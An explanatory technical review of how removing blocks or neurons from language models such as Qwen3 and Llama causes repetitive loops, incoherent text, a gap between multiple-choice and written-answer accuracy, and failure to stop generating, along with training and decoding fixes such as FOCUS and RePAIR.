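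Lower perplexity again did not guarantee better answers. Removing the eight blocks chosen by the greedy search left Llama-3.1-8B with a perplexity of 22.6, compared with 40.4 for ReplaceMe's choice, but its average accuracy on five tests was lower, at 55.4 per cent compared with 57.2. On MMLU it scored 27.0 per cent, close to guessing, while the model with ReplaceMe's choice of blocks removed scored 66.3. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because Shopkhoev and colleagues had defended their rule for choosing blocks largely by its accuracy.

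The search can instead minimise the loss on practice questions. When Su and colleagues did this for MMLU, the pruned Llama scored 67.6 per cent, close to the intact model's 68.4. When they used practice questions from the five other tests, the search gave accuracy 0.9 to 14.1 points higher on the four models than ReplaceMe's rule did with the same questions. On Qwen3.8-27B, the gain was up to 24.6 points.

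Su and colleagues also devised a faster score that ranks single runs without testing any pruned models. For each token $t$, let $\delta_t$ be the error that remains in the stream after the linear repair, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at that point. The score of a run is

$$s=\sum_t (g_t\cdot\delta_t)^2$$

This objective penalises an error only to the extent that the loss is sensitive to it. If the gradient is (0.1, 2), an error of (3, 0) scores 0.09, but the smaller error (0, 1) scores 4. The score is squared because it approximates the KL divergence between the intact and repaired models' predictions. That divergence is at its minimum when there is no error, so its slope there is zero and the first term that matters in its Taylor expansion is quadratic.

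One forward and one backward pass of the intact model give the vectors and gradients needed to score every run of blocks. The run with the lowest score was within 5 per cent of the best single run for 19 of 22 run lengths, compared with 2 of 22 for ReplaceMe's rule. Choosing 12 blocks to remove from Llama-3.1-8B took 33 seconds with this score and 384 seconds with the greedy search. However, the score can be used only to compare single runs, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 95.9, compared with 34.4 for the greedy search.

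### No measurements of stopping

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Su and colleagues measured free generation or stopping. They tested perplexity and questions with fixed answer options, and Su and colleagues list open-ended generation among what they did not test. Shopkhoev and colleagues included competition mathematics, which normally requires a written solution, but they reported only scores, not how long the outputs were or how many ended on their own.

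The nearest evidence is Su and colleagues' check on MMLU, where the next token should be one of four letters. The intact models gave those letters almost all of the probability. With ten blocks removed from Qwen3-14B, ReplaceMe's repaired model gave them only 6 per cent, so it would usually have written something else if it had been writing freely. The models pruned by the greedy search and SLEB, with the same repair, kept at least 80 per cent on the letters, but their accuracy was no better than guessing.

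## How the text of Qwen3-4B changes as blocks are removed

Perplexity and scores on fixed answer options do not describe the text that a pruned model writes by itself. In *ShortOPD*, a paper mainly about retraining pruned models, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined this text as they removed blocks from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 36-block chat model. They removed the blocks with the lowest Block Influence, going from none removed to all 36. At each step, the model answered the same 192 mathematics, programming and open-ended prompts without any retraining.

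For each number of removed blocks, they recorded the share of outputs that ended in a loop and the distinct-2 score. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of consecutive tokens in a text divided by the total number of pairs. If each word is one token, "step step step step step" contains four identical pairs, so its distinct-2 is 0.25. A text that never repeats a pair scores 1.

### Loops first, then incoherent text

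The sweep has three regimes:

| Blocks removed | Text | Outputs ending in a loop | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 | Recognisable language that loops more and more often | Rises steadily, to 84% at nine blocks | Falls |
| About 13 to 34 | Incoherent strings of tokens | Drops sharply | Rises towards the level of random text |
| 35 or 36 | One token repeated | 100% | Not reported |

The intact model opened its solution to a problem about post-it notes with "Let's solve this step by step". With nine blocks removed, one output began "Reason step step: step step step" and continued in the same way. With more blocks removed, another output began with the non-word "Lonisolths~" and included the fragment "Spain possessions JSON".

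The loop detector examines the last 512 tokens of an output. It compares each token with the one a fixed number of places earlier, trying every distance from one to ten. To find a loop, it requires at least 90 per cent of the last 32 comparisons to match. It then extends the loop backwards for as long as the overall match stays at or above 90 per cent. The output counts as looping if the repeated stretch covers at least three cycles and 64 tokens, and makes up at least 128 tokens or 30 per cent of the text examined. The test can miss longer loops, such as a repeated 20-token sentence, so 84 per cent may understate how often the text repeated itself.

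Measured repetition falls after about 12 removals because the model becomes too damaged to sustain a loop. To keep repeating "step", it must use the earlier occurrences of the word to give it a high probability again. A model that can no longer do this produces tokens with no regular pattern for the detector to find. Distinct-2 rises because unrelated tokens rarely form the same pair twice. Judged by these two measures alone, the model would wrongly appear to improve between 12 and 20 removals.

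The single-token loops at the end probably have a simpler cause. With no blocks left, the next-token probabilities depend only on the current token. If a token's most probable successor is itself, greedy decoding will repeat it forever once it appears.

These thresholds come from one model and one way of choosing blocks. For nine removals, Block Influence selected consecutive blocks, 26 to 34, leaving only two blocks after them. Su and colleagues found that removing one long run of blocks without a repair usually raises perplexity more than removing several shorter runs, so a different choice might have kept the text coherent through more removals.

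Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* that looping in Qwen3-8B, which also has 36 blocks, depended heavily on the pruning method. They counted an output as looping if any sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least ten times. The intact model looped in 10 per cent of cases. Removing the block with the lowest Block Influence raised this to 40 per cent, and removing two blocks raised it to 100 per cent. With LaCo, which merges neighbouring blocks, the figures were 3 and 10 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the sweep of Qwen3-4B because Qwen3-8B was writing long chains of reasoning, which give a loop more chances to start.

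A model can also become incoherent without looping first. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed only the attention part or only the feed-forward part of some blocks in Qwen-2.5-7B. They asked how many hair clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. With four parts of either kind removed, the model correctly answered 72. With eight feed-forward parts removed, it wrote phrases such as "your and your a year and your". With eight attention parts removed, it wrote half a sentence and then a string of symbols and digits. They show only one prompt per model, but the example shows that removing the same number of parts can produce either kind of failure.

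### Choosing an answer and writing one

Zhang and colleagues also tested the nine-block cut, which removes about a quarter of the model's parameters, on standard benchmarks. The first four tests below are recognition tasks and the last four are generation tasks:

| Test | Intact model | Nine blocks removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 89.9% | 49.5% | 25% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6% | 41.7% | 25% |
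| MMLU (many subjects) | 70.9% | 41.7% | 25% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 65.2% | 49.8% | 50% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.1% | 1.1% | About 0 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 89.4% | 1.6% | About 0 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 75.0% | 0% | About 0 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 80.5% | 0% | About 0 |

Average accuracy on the recognition tests fell from 76.7 to 45.7 per cent, while the generation scores fell almost to zero. Guessing alone would give about 31 per cent on the recognition tests, so the pruned model kept on average only about a third of the intact model's advantage over guessing, and on WinoGrande it kept none. A third is still a much larger share than on GSM8K, where the pruned model kept about 1 per cent of the original score.

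The pruned model did no better at open-ended writing. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rate answers to four sets of prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The intact model's average ratings ranged from 4.4 to 8.9 across the sets, while the pruned model's ranged from 1.0 to 1.1.

Generation gets worse well before nine blocks are removed. Removing four blocks cut accuracy from 88.1 to 49.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 75.0 to 2.7 per cent on HumanEval. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B when they removed blocks by Block Influence. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME24 score was close to zero once a tenth of the blocks had been removed. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition problems that need thousands of tokens of working.

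Other kinds of pruning produce the same gap between recognition and generation scores. Zhang and colleagues removed 21 per cent of Qwen3-8B's parameters by combining depth and width pruning. Average accuracy on the four recognition tests fell from 79.0 to 69.4 per cent, but the average on the eight generation tests was only 16.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. After width pruning alone removed 30 per cent of Qwen3-4B's parameters, the model averaged 51.1 per cent on recognition and 17.2 on generation.

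### The same questions under three scoring protocols

Most of these comparisons use different questions for recognition and generation, so the generation tests may be harder. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same MMLU questions throughout as they removed single blocks. They compared answer options, scored continuations by the probabilities of their tokens, and had the models write their answers.

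The continuation scores, like the option scores, fell mainly when the earliest blocks were removed. Only the written-answer scores also fell sharply when middle and deep blocks were removed. A continuation can require the model to predict several tokens rather than a single letter, but the tester supplies those tokens, so the model's own mistakes never enter its input. This suggests that written answers score lower partly because the model continues from its own output. Some of the lost points may also come from answers that the scoring script could not find because they were badly formatted.

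Song and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in mathematics. Removing a single block from LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice test, by at most about 6 percentage points. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by 60 points or more. The way of answering explains only part of this gap, because the two tests use different problems and a model can get some MathQA questions right by guessing.

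### Sixty-four attempts at the same problem

A single wrong answer does not show that the model can never produce the right one. Researchers therefore sample several answers to each problem and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $p_i$ is the probability that one attempt at problem $i$ succeeds, then over $N$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

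If the model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts, it has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

With four blocks removed, Zhang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Test | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | Intact model, 1 greedy attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0% | 72.9% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH-500 | 17.7% | 33.4% | 46.9% | 58.6% | 89.4% |
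| HumanEval | 2.7% | 6.0% | 11.6% | 20.1% | 75.0% |
| MBPP | 6.6% | 15.2% | 25.3% | 35.0% | 80.5% |

With 64 attempts, the pruned model scores higher on GSM8K than the intact model does with one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning has "demoted, not erased" the correct solutions. The pruned model can still produce them, but it no longer produces them first.

The table does not include the intact model's score with 64 attempts, which would be the fairer comparison. The single-attempt column seems to be an average over sampled answers, because 2.7 per cent of HumanEval's 164 problems is not a whole number, so part of the drop from the intact model's greedy score may come from sampling. A user would get the pass@64 accuracy only if something else could pick out the correct answer among the 64.

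The demotion account fits MATH-500 and the programming tests less well. If every HumanEval problem had the same 2.7 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, the model would solve 83 per cent of them within 64 attempts. It solved 20 per cent, so its successes were concentrated in a small group of problems. Its chance of success on the other 80 per cent may be tiny or zero, and 64 attempts are too few to determine which.

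The distinction between demotion and erasure matters less in practice for long outputs. Suppose a program depends on 20 critical tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 80 per cent, it gets all 20 right about once in 87 attempts. At 50 per cent, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, even though every correct token is still easy to find in its predictions.

Wang and colleagues found a similar limit on AIME24. Sampling up to 32 answers helped pruned versions of Qwen3-8B, but it did not close the gap to the intact model when two or more blocks were removed.

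### Where the lost answer ranks

The phrase "demoted, not erased" comes from Wen and colleagues' study of weight pruning in Qwen3-8B. Their evidence is more direct because they measured how highly the model ranked the first token of the correct answer. On questions that the pruned model could still answer by choosing from a list but not by writing the answer itself, that token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. On questions that the intact model had already got wrong, its median rank was 17.

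They also compared the pruned model with the intact one, which the best-of-64 results do not do. Across questions in nine languages, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent, but the share of questions with a correct answer among ten samples fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent. Adding one worked example to the prompt also removed much of the damage. It cut the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points for Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 for Arabic, though the example may have helped partly by showing how an answer should look.

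Demotion is more likely in this test than in mathematics or code, for two reasons. The answers were only a few words long, so ranking one token higher could be enough to correct an answer. Each prompt also contained a passage to answer from, so the model did not have to remember the fact. In one example, the intact model dated the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The second answer counted as wrong, although it is only less precise.

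Even here, demotion did not explain every failure. When greedy decoding failed, ten samples included the right answer in 59 per cent of cases in Swahili, but in only 12 per cent in Bengali and Telugu. Among Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8- and 14-billion versions clearly lost more of their ability to write the answer than of their ability to pick it from a list. The smaller models lost at least as much of their ability to pick the answer as of their ability to write it.

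### Why fixed options hide the damage

He and colleagues set out to explain the gap by tracing how pruning affects three stages of a prediction: the residual stream vector, the logits and the probabilities. They mostly removed attention or feed-forward parts rather than whole blocks. In a chat version of Mistral-7B, removing eight feed-forward parts lowered the average on five multiple-choice tests from 69.3 to 64.3 per cent, but the average on five generation tests fell from 22.3 to 0.8 per cent. Removing eight attention parts instead gave averages of 69.8 per cent on the multiple-choice tests and 13.2 per cent on the generation tests.

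When they compared predictions before and after the removal of a single part, the vectors generally pointed in nearly the same direction, and the logits matched even more closely. The probabilities differed much more. He and colleagues attribute this to the softmax. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the change in token $i$'s logit, $P$ the intact model's probabilities and $T$ the temperature. The pruned model's probability for each token is then

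$$Q(i)=\frac{P(i)\,e^{\Delta z_i/T}}{\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\Delta z/T}\right]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is an average weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\Delta z/T}\right]-\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\Delta z]}{T}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_P(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

The approximation comes from expanding the exponential and the logarithm for small changes. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the prediction stays the same. Uneven changes alter the prediction, especially when they are among tokens that were already probable.

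If three tokens have logits of 20, 19 and 5, and pruning changes these to 19, 20 and 5, the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.999. But the first token's probability falls from 73 to 27 per cent, and the second token becomes the most likely. The exact KL divergence is 0.46, and the approximation gives 0.39.

However, the softmax cannot be the whole explanation, because it never changes the order of the tokens. Greedy decoding would choose the same token from the logits alone. In the example, the logits were already damaged, but cosine similarity did not show it. For greedy decoding, it matters more how many tokens have logits close to the highest and how many tokens the model has to generate.

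A multiple-choice test compares only the probabilities of the option letters. He and colleagues found that these letters were usually not among the model's most probable next tokens, either before or after pruning. Pruning often left the order of the letters unchanged even when it changed the top of the ranking a lot. Suppose a pruned model gives B a probability of 2 per cent, A 1 per cent, and C and D half a per cent each, leaving 96 per cent for other tokens. The test counts B as the model's answer, although the model would almost certainly have begun with something else if it were writing freely.

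Free writing requires hundreds of such choices, each from the whole vocabulary. A model can recover from some mistakes, but others change the context for the rest of the output. He et al. compared the intact Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that lacked eight attention parts. Given the same prompt, the two made similar predictions for the first generated token. The difference rose sharply within a few steps and stayed high.

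They trace the later errors to two sources. The missing parts disturb the processing of the current token, and attention brings in disturbed information from earlier tokens. The disturbance from the prompt is fixed once the model has processed the prompt, but the disturbance from the generated text can grow with every token.

Part of the measured difference may be harmless, though. Once two models have produced different words, they are continuing different texts, so their predictions should differ even if both will reach a correct answer. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B without four attention parts worded its solution to the clips problem differently from the intact model but reached the same answer, 72. He and colleagues saw a similar late jump in a model with compressed weights and attributed it mainly to surplus text after the question had been answered.

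Accumulated errors also cannot explain failures at the first token of an answer, because the model has not yet generated any text that could contain an error. In the failed answers that Wen and colleagues examined, the correct first token was often no longer ranked highest.

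## Models that answer correctly and then fail to stop

Some pruned models answer correctly but then keep generating text. The clearest case from block removal is the chat version of Mistral-7B without block 24. Shrestha and colleagues deleted the model's blocks one at a time, and removing this one sharply raised both of their repetition measures with no matching drop in task scores. They read the outputs and found that the model gave a valid response and then rambled on.

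Repetition can leave a model's score unchanged because a scoring script checks only the answer. A 100-token answer gets the same score if 900 tokens of repeated phrases follow it, even though nine-tenths of the output is then repetition.

Shrestha and colleagues also plotted how each deletion changed the average length of the responses, but readers cannot tell from an average how many responses failed to end. If a tenth of the responses run to a cap of 1,000 tokens and the rest stay at 200, the average rises from 200 to 280. It would rise by the same amount if every response ended normally but was 40 per cent longer.

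*vSkipper* (2026) reports how often outputs reached the context limit under a related technique, which skips different blocks for different tokens instead of deleting any. On GSM8K, 99 requests to FlexiDepth, a model that uses this technique, reached the limit, compared with 3 for its base model. FlexiDepth wrote an average of 330 tokens per request, compared with 116 for the base model. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, FlexiDepth's outputs were up to 24 per cent shorter than the base model's. The two models ran on different software, which may account for part of the difference.

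### Three ways to miss the end

An output can run on for three reasons. Pruning may lower the end token's probability after a complete answer, so that another token ranks first. The model may never complete an answer, because it continues from its own output and its text can drift away from anything the intact model would have written, as He and colleagues describe. Or the text may enter a loop, in which each repetition makes the next more likely and leaves the end token with almost no probability.

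One of these failures can lead to another. Mistral without block 24 completed its answers, so it must first have failed to produce the end token. The rise in repetition suggests that it often fell into a loop afterwards.

A teacher-forced test can check the end token separately, by supplying a finished answer and recording the probability of the end token after it.

### The chance of never stopping

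Let $e_t$ be the probability of the end token at step $t$. If the software samples from all the tokens, the chance that the output is still running after $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{still running after } n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

Suppose an intact model gives the end token a probability of 95 per cent when its answer is complete. Pruning lowers this to 40 per cent and raises the probability of a token that starts another sentence to 45 per cent. Greedy decoding will always write the extra sentence, while sampling will stop 40 per cent of the time.

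What happens next depends on the surplus text. In the table, the model can stop only at the end of a sentence. The end token's probability either stays at 40 per cent each time or halves with every sentence, as it might in a loop:

| Chances to stop so far | Still running, probability stays at 40% | Still running, probability halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 48% |
| 5 | 8% | 40% |
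| 10 | 0.6% | 39% |

If the probability of stopping after each sentence stays at 40 per cent, sampling ends nearly every output within ten sentences. If it starts at 40 per cent and halves after each sentence, about 39 per cent of outputs never stop on their own, however high the length limit. Greedy decoding never stops in either case, as long as another token is always more likely than the stop token.

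A model that never completes its answer may not reach any point where stopping is likely. If the end token has a probability of 0.01 per cent at every step, 90 per cent of sampled outputs will reach a cap of 1,024 tokens.

Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If $p$ is 0.9 and one token has a probability of 0.91, only that token is kept, so an end token with a probability of 0.04 cannot be drawn. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) showed in theory that decoding rules which discard some tokens can produce endless outputs, and found the same problem in GPT-2, a model with no blocks removed.

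### Finished answers from width-pruned models

The most detailed counts of correct answers that fail to stop come from width pruning. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed 5 to 35 per cent of the feed-forward neurons from every block of four Qwen2.5 chat models, but kept all the blocks and their attention parts. The four were a mathematics model and a code model, each in 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

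The pruning method compared each neuron's average activation on prompts from the model's own task with its activation on reading questions and everyday conversation. It divided the difference by the neuron's standard deviation and removed the neurons with the lowest scores. It measured activations only on the prompts, not on the answers, so a neuron that helps produce the end token but does little while the model reads a question could get a low score. This may be one reason the pruned models had trouble stopping.

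The models then wrote up to 1,024 tokens with greedy decoding. Siam and colleagues call an output a "trap" if it lacks an end token or falls into a repetitive loop. In a Type 1 trap, the model reasons sensibly, gives a properly formatted answer and then continues with repeated symbols or phrases. In a Type 2 trap, the text breaks down before the model reaches an answer. In one Type 1 example, three customers buy one DVD each, two buy two each and three buy none. The model gave the correct total, 7, and then began to loop.

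The results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K, before and after LoRA training, were:

| Neurons removed | Correct | Traps | Correct after LoRA | Traps after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.5% | – | – |
| 10% | 92.2% | 2.4% | 92.6% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 89.2% | 16.9% | 90.3% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 27.5% | 88.2% | 5.4% |
| 25% | 82.9% | 45.7% | 86.1% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 99.7% | 80.6% | 22.8% |
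| 35% | 57.8% | 99.5% | 73.8% | 18.1% |

Siam and colleagues say that most of this model's traps were Type 1, and the totals support this. With 25 per cent of the neurons removed, the model answered 1,093 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems correctly and 603 outputs were traps, so at least 377 outputs were both correct and traps. With 30 per cent removed, at least 902 of the 906 correct outputs failed to stop properly.

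Greedy decoding always picks the highest-ranked token, so a Type 1 trap shows that some other token ranked above the end token after the finished answer, but not by how much. The solutions all end with the answer in a LaTeX box (a formatting command that draws a frame around it), so the end token may have had a similar lead in most of them before pruning. If pruning removed that lead in almost all of them at once, this could explain the jump from 45.7 to 99.7 per cent. Siam and colleagues conclude that pruning disrupts the prediction of the end token, but they did not measure its probability. They also did not test sampling, which might have ended many of these outputs if the end token was a close second.

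The other models behaved differently. With 30 per cent of its neurons removed, the 7-billion-parameter code model had traps in only 11.5 per cent of its outputs. The smaller code model had traps in 92 per cent of its outputs with 35 per cent of its neurons removed, but it then solved only 6.7 per cent of the HumanEval problems, so few of those traps can have followed a working program. The code models' trap rates are all multiples of half a per cent, which suggests that they were measured on 200 prompts rather than on HumanEval's 164 problems. If so, they cannot be matched with the accuracy figures output by output.

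Pruning can also affect stopping in one language more than in another. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) tested models whose feed-forward parts contain many alternative networks, called experts. After researchers removed a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash's experts, which they chose using English text, the model reached a 256-token limit in 27 to 36 per cent of its translations from English into Lithuanian. The pruned models' Lithuanian also contained non-words and broken letters, so many of these translations were poor as well as too long.

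### Stopping recovers more easily than accuracy

The LoRA training made two passes over 7,500 GSM8K problems for the mathematics models and 7,000 programming examples for the code models. It reduced the larger mathematics model's trap rate from 45.7 to 5.9 per cent with 25 per cent of the neurons removed, and from 99.7 to 22.8 per cent with 30 per cent removed. After training, more traps remained at 15 per cent pruning than at 20 or 25 per cent.

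In the smaller code model with 35 per cent of its neurons removed, training cut traps from 92 to 1.5 per cent but raised accuracy only from 6.7 to 31.1 per cent, about half the intact model's 62.8 per cent. A working program requires many correct choices. Stopping may be easier to learn because it requires only one token when the answer is complete, and every complete training example can teach it.

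A model that stops reliably may still get every answer wrong. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed half the blocks of Qwen3.5-9B and tested the pruned model on competition problems. Only 7 per cent of the model's attempts reached the token cap, but none of its 2,048 attempts at each problem was correct.

### Rules that force an ending

Software can also stop the output without any training. Siam and colleagues describe a rule that ends the output as soon as it contains a complete LaTeX box, because they prompt the model to put its final answer in one. The rule would not change the accuracy of a Type 1 output, which already counted as correct, but it would save a lot of time. Removing 30 per cent of the neurons raised the speed of the 7-billion-parameter model from 35.8 to 40.9 tokens per second. If a solution needs 250 tokens, the intact model finishes in 7 seconds,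 while a pruned model that runs to 1,024 tokens takes 25 seconds.

The rule works only when the end of the answer has a recognisable form. A letter or an essay has no box, and a Type 2 trap may never produce one. If the model boxes an intermediate result, the rule cuts off the rest of the solution. Siam and colleagues show one output that the rule ended correctly, but they do not report how often it succeeded.

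A more general approach is to raise the end token's logit at every step. In the earlier example, where the end token had a probability of 40 per cent and its rival 45, adding 0.12 would put the end token first. In a loop where the end token has 0.01 per cent and the next repeated token has 99, the increase would have to be about 9.2, which would also cut off many good answers partway through.

*Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), which aims to shorten the answers of intact models, warns that a token cap or a simple increase in the stop token's score cuts answers off wherever it takes effect. Its method adjusts the increase based on the response's length and the model's uncertainty. A pruned model would still stop before reaching its answer if the increase came too early.

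### How a text enters a loop and stays there

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, study loops in more detail. They compared an intact Llama model with width-pruned and depth-pruned versions, both fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses. Each model continued Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens, and an output counted as repetitive if repeated segments made up most of it:

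| Repetitive outputs | Intact | Width-pruned | Depth-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With top-p sampling | 5.9% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| With greedy decoding | 26.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% |

The two kinds of pruning led to similar amounts of looping, even after fine-tuning. These figures do not measure failure to stop, because a passage from an article need not end within 200 tokens.

To test how loops begin, Lee and colleagues found where the first loop started in each of the intact model's repetitive outputs, changed only the next two tokens, and let the model continue. They chose the replacements from the two most probable candidates. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent with greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent with sampling. The greedy result is more convincing because greedy decoding would otherwise have produced the same loop again. With sampling, a fresh attempt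 might have avoided some of the loops even if no tokens had been changed.

They divide the risk into loop entry, the chance that a text ever reaches a loop, and loop persistence, the chance that it stays there for one more token. If $R$ is the chance of entry, $\rho$ the highest persistence in the loop and $\ell$ the number of consecutive steps needed for the output to count as repetitive, they give the bound

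$$P(\text{repetitive})\le R\,\rho^{\ell}$$

If $R$ is 20 per cent, $\rho$ is 0.99 and $\ell$ is 60, the bound is 10.9 per cent. Halving the chance of entry halves the bound, while lowering persistence to 0.95 instead reduces it to 0.9 per cent. The formula assumes that a text enters a loop only once, but a text that escapes one loop can enter another, so the bound is a guide rather than a strict limit.

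Under top-p sampling, persistence depends on the tokens that remain after the unlikely ones have gone. Let $a$ be the total probability of the remaining tokens that continue the loop, and $e$ the total for those that leave it, which Lee and colleagues call the escape mass. Then

$$\rho=\frac{a}{a+e}$$

Suppose the repeated token has a probability of 80 per cent and the next two have 7 and 5. With nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$, all three are kept, and the probability of repeating the token again (the persistence) is 80/92, or 0.87. If the repeated token's probability rises to 91 per cent, only that token is kept and persistence is 1. The model can leave the loop by producing the end token or any word that takes the text somewhere new, so a higher probability of leaving (the escape mass) makes the loop shorter but doesn't necessarily make the model stop.

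### Two training objectives against loops

Lee and colleagues argue that pruning followed by ordinary distillation, in which the pruned model learns to match the intact model's probabilities, can increase the risk of loops in two ways. The pruned model may give more probability to tokens that the intact model almost rules out, which makes it more likely to enter a loop. It may also favour just one continuation where the intact model has several good ones, which makes a loop harder to leave.

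FOCUS changes how much each token counts in the distillation loss. If the intact model gives a token probability $q$ and the pruned model gives it $p$, the loss at one position is

$$L=\sum_v w_v\,q_v\ln\frac{q_v}{p_v},\qquad w_v=q_v^{\beta}+(1-q_v)^{\gamma}$$

The weight $w_v$ is highest for tokens to which the intact model assigns a probability near 0 or 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pruned model's logits is $Z(p-\tilde q)$, where $\tilde q_v=w_vq_v/Z$ and $Z=\sum_v w_vq_v$. Training therefore moves the pruned model's probabilities towards the reweighted probabilities $\tilde q$, with the gradient scaled by $Z$.

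For example, suppose both exponents are 2. If the intact model assigns three tokens probabilities of 95, 4 and 1 per cent, the targets barely change and $Z$ is 0.91. If it assigns them 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the targets become 55, 31 and 14 per cent and $Z$ is 0.57. FOCUS puts more weight on positions where the intact model is confident, and shifts more probability to less likely tokens where it is not. In a test on 200 responses, top-p sampling kept an average of 202 tokens with FOCUS, compared with 149 with ordinary distillation.

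RePAIR trains on pairs of continuations. The pruned model writes until it produces a repetitive output, and the software cuts the text just before the first repetition. The intact model then writes a new continuation from that point. If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the pruned model's average losses per token on the new and the repetitive continuation, the training loss is

$$L=\max(0,\;m+\ell^+-\ell^-)$$

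where $m$ is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1 and losses of 2.5 on the good text and 0.5 on the loop, $L$ is 3. It reaches zero only when the loop's loss exceeds that of the good text by at least 1. About 4,000 pairs reduced repetition nearly as much as the full 12,000.

The main experiments use width pruning, but Lee and colleagues also removed seven blocks from Llama-3.2-3B with the Shortened LLaMA method. The models continued Wikipedia passages for 100 tokens with top-p sampling. An output counted as repetitive if one repeated segment covered at least 30 per cent of it:

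| Model and training | Repetitive outputs | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, width-pruned by 25%: distillation | 7.3% | 21.7 | 60.4% |
| The same model: distillation and RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.1 | 61.4% |
| The same model: FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.3 | 60.0% |
| The same model: FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.1 | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, seven blocks removed: distillation | 10.6% | 32.7 | 52.4% |
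| The same model: FOCUS | 2.2% | 33.1 | 51.9% |
| The same model: FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.8% | 33.7 | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from FOCUS. Combining it with DITTO, an older method that trains against artificially repeated sentences, worked about as well as combining it with RePAIR, giving repetition rates of 0.5 per cent for the width-pruned model and 1.0 per cent for the depth-pruned one.

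Fewer loops did not always make the text noticeably better overall. Another language model, instructed to put repetition first, compared continuations from ordinary distillation and FOCUS and preferred each in 40.1 per cent of cases. Ordinary distillation produced loops in only 7.3 per cent of outputs, so most comparisons had no loop to penalise. FOCUS with RePAIR beat FOCUS alone by 41.4 to 36.0 per cent.

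Lee and colleagues also tested a width-pruned chat model on 1,000 instructions, where a response should end when it is complete. Repetitive responses fell from 2.0 per cent with distillation to 0.2 per cent with FOCUS and RePAIR. They did not report how many responses ended with the end token, so neither method has been shown to fix the rambling seen in Mistral.

### Do late blocks sharpen the end token?

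Block 24 is about three-quarters of the way through Mistral's 32 blocks. Lad and colleagues found that neurons that lower the probabilities of particular tokens are common near the output. Late blocks may therefore make the end token more likely by suppressing tokens that would otherwise continue a finished answer. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) supports the general idea. In GPT-2, the correct next token typically emerged around the middle blocks, and later blocks raised its probability. But the study covered tokens in general, not the end token specifically. Zhang and colleagues removed nine late blocks from Qwen3-4B, which made most outputs loop but also eliminated nearly all the correct answers, so the result cannot isolate an effect on stopping. Siam and colleagues removed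 the same share of neurons from every block, so the traps they counted do not help locate the cause either.

The computation that leads a model to stop may also begin well before the last blocks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studied an intact model writing sentences of a requested length. Three attention heads in block 18 read the requested length, and their combined output was largest just before the sentence reached that length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a simple linear calculation on the residual stream can estimate how many tokens remain. The study excluded every output that reached the length cap, so it does not show what happens to this information when a model fails to stop.

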